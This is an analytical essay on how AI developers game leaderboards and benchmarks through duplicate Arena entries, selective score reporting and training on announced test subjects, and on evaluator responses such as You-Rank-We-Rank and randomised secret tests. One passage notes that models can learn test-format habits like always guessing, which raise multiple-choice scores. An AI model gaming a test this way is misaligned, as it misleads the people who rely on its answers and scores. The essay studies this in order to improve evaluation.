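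Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and limit each developer to about three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither rule. If the variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, the expected gain is about 5 points with three variants, compared with 13 with 27. The site now keeps a public list of retired models, as they recommended, and reweights the regression to account for showing some models more often than others. Reweighting can't replace the missing data on how retired models would have performed on newer prompts.

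Arena has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. LMArena (2026) announced that it was selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and that annualised revenue from these sales had passed $30 million by December 2025. This makes it more important for Arena to have clear public rules, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

### Entering copies of the same model

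Even if all scores were published, developers who cared mainly about having the top score would still have an incentive to submit more models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that every entry is public, voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and each pair of entries gets the same number of votes. In this setup, a developer wants to finish first in one or more rankings, such as all models or only open-weight ones, and can enter several copies of the same model without the site knowing.

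Entering an extra copy of a model gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. It also adds an opponent for every other model, which slightly changes all the ratings and may help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough entries and votes, the extra chance outweighs the change in ratings, provided that the model has a real chance of winning and the developer isn't already certain to win. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

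Hays and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating new votes, treating the site's published ratings on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. With one extra copy, some models gained around eight places on average in the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes, and almost disappeared for the best and worst models.

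Real entries can be similar without being copies. ITHome's October table lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 twice each in the top ten, with and without the "high" setting. Banning similar entries would remove a comparison between settings that users may well want. With more than 65,000 votes for each entry, the extra luck also adds less than a point.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each developer ranks its own models before the votes come in. The site then estimates the ratings as usual. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its rating to match. Suppose two copies of a model with a true rating of 1500 score 1492 and 1508. The developer's top rating is 1508 under the current system. Under the new rule, it is 1508 if the developer ranked the higher-scoring copy first and 1492 if it ranked the other first.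 These outcomes are equally likely because the copies are identical, so the developer's top rating averages 1500 and the extra copy does not raise it.

In the simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from copying to about zero, although a few models still gained up to two places. It also brought the overall ranking closer to the true order, because developers' rankings of their own models added information. The overall ranking improved even when those developers' rankings contained substantial errors. But the simulations assumed that every vote followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so they don't show how the rule would work with voters who reward length or a friendly tone.

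Developers may also have a reason to lie. A company might have a closed model and a slightly worse open one that could come first among open models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, bad luck for the closed model will pull down the open one too. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but two models might then be ordered differently in different rankings. In another version, the site ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell two models apart.

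A live leaderboard is a harder case because developers can enter models one at a time. A developer could submit a copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored well by luck. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to later work, but Arena would have to solve it before it could safely adopt the rule.

### Choosing which scores to report

A developer can make a similar selection from its own test results. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the differences between their scores on 20 tests have a standard deviation of 2 points. If one developer reports only the five tests on which its model does best relative to the other, its model will appear to lead by an average of 2.4 points. If the differences are due to noise, repeating those five tests will remove the lead. If each model is better at different things, the lead will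 remain, but it won't extend to the other 15 tests, as readers might assume. In effect, the developer has chosen the aggregation weights after seeing the scores and given 15 tests a weight of zero.

The choice of settings offers similar opportunities. In October 2026 Arena listed Claude Opus 5.5 at the "high" setting in its text ranking and at "max" in its web-development ranking. Arena also lists a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs in OpenAI's own coding tool. These labels are useful, but an advertisement that gave only a model's name and its best rank in each table could combine results from different products.

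Readers seldom see the scores that developers leave out, so it is hard to measure how often developers do this. Some omissions are visible, such as the sparse reporting of safety benchmarks and the systems that providers kept out of MLCommons' results. If readers knew that a developer had run a test, they could treat a missing score as a sign of a bad one. Usually they can't tell whether the score was bad or the developer never ran the test, so leaving it out does the developer little harm. Arena's rule for models that are already public avoids this problem, because the developer can't stop testing once it has begun and the site publishes the score.

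## Keeping the test questions secret or random

Evaluators can also keep secret which questions will count, so that developers can't prepare for those questions alone. A score from a few randomly chosen questions is noisier, but the evaluator accepts the noise to get one that better matches what they want to measure.

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the exam. The magazine U.S. News, by contrast, publishes the formula for its law school ranking. Schools have responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

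### When an unpredictable bonus balances effort

Both examples come from *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), which analyzes when an employer gains by hiding how it will calculate a bonus. In its model, adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, the employer wants effort on two tasks, and only the worker knows which one they find easier. If the employer announces an equal bonus for both, the worker does only the easier task. The employer could solve this by paying a bigger bonus for the harder task, but it doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because a worker who finds the first task easy will choose the contract that pays more for it.

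Suppose instead that the employer will pay for only one task, chosen by a coin toss, and reveals the result after the work is done. A worker who neglects a task now has a 50% chance of a poor bonus, and one who dislikes risk will insure against this by doing both. As long as the worker does both, the gap between the two efforts is

ln λ / (rb)

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, r is the worker's risk aversion and b is the bonus rate.

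If the harder task is 1.2 times as burdensome and the bonus rate is 1, a worker with a risk aversion of 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 1, the worker puts in 0.31 and 0.12. If risk aversion is below about 0.4, the worker does only the easier task, as with an announced bonus.

The insurance that the coin toss provides requires paying the worker more for bearing risk. If risk aversion is 4 and the noise in each task's measurement has a variance of 0.02, the worker needs about 0.041 in compensation for risk, compared with 0.017 under an announced equal bonus that produces the same total effort. Most of the difference arises because the bonus rate has to be higher and the pay depends on one noisy measurement instead of two. The coin toss itself adds very little, because the worker has nearly balanced the two tasks.

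In this example, the random bonus is still worthwhile if the employer needs both tasks badly enough. If three quarters of the employer's benefit depends on whichever task gets less effort, the employer's surplus is 0.053 with the random bonus and 0.046 with the best announced contracts. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge, isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or works for an employer who doesn't need effort balanced between them. The random scheme does best when the tasks are almost equally easy and the measurements have little noise.

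This is a doubtful basis for AI evaluation, because a large developer may not care much about luck in one test score. The corresponding argument about benchmarks depends on what the developer believes the evaluator might test.

### Secret questions on announced subjects

Makers of private benchmarks often keep the questions secret but announce the subjects, so a developer can prepare a model for a subject without seeing the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that such "training on the test task" distorts comparisons between model families. They propose giving every model the same relevant training before comparing them.

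*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains why hidden questions now offer less protection. A task precise enough for a test is also precise enough for reinforcement learning, and platforms such as Harbor serve both purposes, so the training tasks may closely resemble the hidden ones. A model can also learn habits that suit the test format, such as always guessing, which raises scores on multiple-choice medical questions but is harmful when a doctor relies on the answer.

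Companies respond in the same way to published criteria. Truong and Koyejo cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. Scores jumped after the first edition, and Truong and Koyejo attribute the jump to companies learning which items counted. Some of the new disclosures may still have been useful, since the index exists to encourage disclosure.

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, keeps its prompts secret but makes its hazard categories public. A developer could still add the disclaimers the graders look for without seeing any of the prompts. MLCommons has published few results for newer systems, so it is unclear how well the secrecy works.

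### Drawing the subject at random

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding the subjects tested as well as the questions. In their model, a task can be a single prompt or a set of questions on one subject. Neither the evaluator nor the developers know every task that matters, and developers may have private tests that the evaluator doesn't know about.

| Symbol | Meaning |
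|---|---|
| f | A task |
| θ | A model the developer could build |
| f(θ) | That model's score on the task |
| μ | How much each task matters to society, as shares that add up to 1 |
| π̃ | The developer's belief about which task the evaluator will draw, also as shares |
| B | The most that any one task's score can change when the developer builds a different model |
| TV(μ, π̃) | The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares |

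The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model, and finally the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the result. Society's benefit is the average of the model's scores on all tasks, weighted by μ.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of test tasks, the developer maximizes its score on that list and has no reason to work on anything else, however important. The evaluator can't solve this by listing every task that matters, because it doesn't know them all.

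Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows, without saying what they are. The developer's expected score is the average over all tasks, weighted by π̃. If the developer thinks the evaluator might test a task, it has a reason to work on that task, even if the evaluator has no such test.

For example, suppose maths, coding, translation and medical advice matter equally, and the evaluator can test only the first two. The developer has limited capacity, so the squares of its four scores can't add up to more than 1. The best possible model scores 0.5 on each. If the evaluator announces that it will test maths and coding, the developer builds a model that scores 0.71 on those and zero on the others, for a true average of 0.354. If the evaluator keeps its subjects secret and the developer puts the chances at 30% each for maths and coding and 20% each for the others, the model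 scores 0.59 on the first two and 0.39 on the others, for a true average of 0.490.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible average:

shortfall ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π̃)

In the example, each belief is 5 percentage points from the true share, so the distance is 0.1. With B = 1, the bound is 0.4, while the actual shortfall is 0.01. The shortfall cannot exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25.

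A shorter argument halves the bound. For each task, take the best model's score minus the score of the model the developer built. The shortfall is the average of these differences weighted by μ. The average weighted by π̃ can't be positive, because the developer chose its model to do best under π̃, so subtracting it can't reduce the shortfall. The result is the sum over tasks of (μ − π̃) × difference, which is at most 2B × TV(μ, π̃) because each difference lies between −B and B.

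The benefit depends entirely on the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator can test. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator can test only maths and coding, the average falls back to 0.354. The developer may be able to guess this easily from the evaluator's past work, staff and partners. If the developer knows fewer of the important tasks than the evaluator does, it might also learn something useful from an announced list.

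Unlike the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model, this developer doesn't have to dislike risk, because society is assumed to want a high average rather than balance. That assumption suits general usefulness better than safety, because good maths scores don't make up for a serious hazard.

### More tasks, less noise, more leaks

A score from a single random task is very noisy. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of σ across tasks, its average score on k randomly drawn tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, or somewhat less if k is a large share of the evaluator's tasks. With σ = 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for one task and 4 points for 25. Asking more questions on the same task barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from which task was drawn.

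Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some of the noise. Truong and Koyejo's rule is that the evaluator needs about 4σ²/d² tasks to detect an average difference of d with 95% confidence, where σ is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores across tasks. If that standard deviation is 10 points and the average difference is 2 points, the evaluator needs about 100 tasks.

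However, a developer learns from every task it sees. Truong and colleagues assume that each round reveals the k tasks used and that the developer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If N tasks matter to society, then after t rounds the developer's belief gives the observed tasks a weight of

kt / (kt + N)

and its original belief the rest. With 400 tasks, ten rounds of 4 tasks give a weight of 9%, and ten rounds of 32 give 44%. If the evaluator keeps drawing from the same narrow set, the developer eventually learns what that set contains and specializes in it. Keeping the tasks secret after each round would slow this down, but a developer who runs the model on its own servers still receives the prompts, as happens on Arena.

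The evaluator can respond by changing what it tests. It can use complaints from users and reviews of coverage to find important tasks missing from the test, then replace part of the test with them. If it replaces a share ρ of the test each round, what the developer has learned goes out of date after roughly 1/ρ rounds, and the test moves closer to what society wants.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated from these answers how much each question depends on eight underlying skills, and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about four of the skills and could use only 90 of the tasks. In a single round, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks built nearly the best possible model when the test was random. When the test was announced, the developer's model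 fell well short of the best possible one, however many of the 90 tasks the evaluator published.

They then ran the game for 200 rounds. With no correction, the loss from specialization kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. When the evaluator replaced 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The contour lines on their map of total loss run from 0.087 to 7.8, and the loss was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly. Truong and colleagues think many benchmarks do both by default. They note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

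The simulation is good evidence that the theory works under its own assumptions, but much weaker evidence about companies. Only the questions are based on real data, and the simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes.

### How many tasks to use

Truong and Koyejo combine the two costs into one loss per round:

loss = σ²/k + γk/ρ

The first term is noise. The second is the cost of letting the developer learn about the test, and γ sets how much the evaluator minds this compared with noise. As k rises, the first term falls and the second rises. The loss is lowest when −σ²/k² + γ/ρ = 0, which gives

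k* = σ√(ρ/γ)

and a loss of 2σ√(γ/ρ). The table uses their example, with σ = 5 and γ = 0.05.

| Share of the test replaced each round (ρ) | Best number of tasks (k*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3.2 |

An evaluator who replaces a fifth of the test each round should use 10 tasks. Using 5 or 20 instead raises the loss from 5 to 6.25, so a moderate mistake does little harm, but using 100 raises it to about 25.

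"Strategic Evaluation" uses a different loss, σ²/k + k/(ρN + k). The part of the loss due to leaks can't exceed 1, because a developer who already knows the test has nothing more to learn. If the evaluator corrects the test so slowly that ρN is no more than σ², the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible, whereas under the textbook formula it would be to use very few.

The simulation results don't closely match either formula. With a noise variance of 2 and 10% of the test replaced per round, the paper's formula gives 11.5 tasks, but 34 did best. With 1% replaced, the formula gives 9.7, but 3 did best. Truong and colleagues point out that many values of k are nearly as good at the 10% rate. Still, a tenfold rise in ρ raised the simulated optimum elevenfold, compared with about threefold under the textbook's rule and 1.2-fold under the paper's. In practice, an evaluator who updates the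 test faster can use more tasks. Calculating the right number for a real benchmark requires estimates of ρ and γ, and Truong and colleagues leave measuring ρ to later work.

An evaluator can also slow the leaks by usually publishing the score on an open set of questions. In Truong and Koyejo's method, the evaluator tests each model on both an open set and a secret set, and adds random noise to the secret score. It publishes the open score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it publishes the noisy secret score. With the settings they suggest, the evaluator would publish the secret score for an honest developer's model in about 5% of rounds, so the developer would learn about the secret test 20 times more slowly. It would usually publish the secret score for a model that did much better on the open set than on the secret one. The developer would still learn about the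 secret test eventually, and would then have the same reason to specialize as before, which only correcting the test would remove.

### What developers would tell an evaluator

To correct a test, the evaluator must find out what the test is missing, and developers may already know. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) examines when an agent under evaluation would reveal a useful metric that the evaluator has never thought of. In the paper's model, the evaluator offers a price for a task, and the agent does the task if the price covers the agent's cost. The metric is related to that cost, so an evaluator who knows about the metric can offer different prices for different cases.

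Suppose a public funder pays a developer to fix faults in its model. Each fix is worth 100 to the funder and costs the developer 10, 40, 75 or 85, with equal probability, but the funder can't see the cost. The developer knows of two metrics, one that identifies the two most expensive kinds of fix and one that identifies the cheapest.

| Metric revealed | Prices the funder offers | Funder's average gain | Developer's average gain |
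|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Identifies the two costliest kinds | 85 for those, 40 for the rest | 37.5 | 10 |
| Identifies the cheapest kind | 10 for that, 40 for the rest | 37.5 | 0 |

The funder gains equally from either metric, but the developer will reveal only the first, because it brings in extra paid work while the second removes the profit on easy work. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the party under evaluation may prefer to reveal a metric with noise added, and that both sides can then do better than if the metric stayed hidden.

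If AI developers reason the same way, they will readily explain why a test is hard or expensive to do well on, but not which scores they can raise cheaply. Evaluators who rely on developers' suggestions will therefore get a biased picture of how easily scores can be raised. The model also assumes that the developer can't falsify a metric after revealing it, and it covers only metrics related to cost. A developer may have a stronger reason to hide a metric that would show its product harming people. Users have no such reason, so their reports can help.

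### Who checks a secret test

Secrecy also hides the evaluator's own mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only the scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests publishing the procedures while keeping the current questions hidden. For example, an evaluator could explain how it writes, checks and draws its questions, and let independent auditors read the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish old questions after replacing them. However, the published procedures must leave some doubt about which subjects may come up, or drawing subjects at random will lose its benefit.

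Evaluators have their own interests. Truong and colleagues assume an evaluator who wants what is best for society, but Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. An evaluator with secret questions could give a favoured customer hints about the test, and outsiders would struggle to detect the resulting differential bias. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, which cover access to models, payments that depend on results, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case.

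Even an honestly run secret test can reward the wrong abilities. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and compared public benchmarks with partly hidden ones. They measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. Hiding part of the test narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part gave more credit for. For instance, if the hidden questions favour reasoning but customers mostly need clear communication, keeping the questions secret won't correct how much credit the test gives each ability.

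Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. A direct test would be to choose at random which benchmark subjects to announce and which to keep secret, then check which group's scores better predict how useful new models are to their users.
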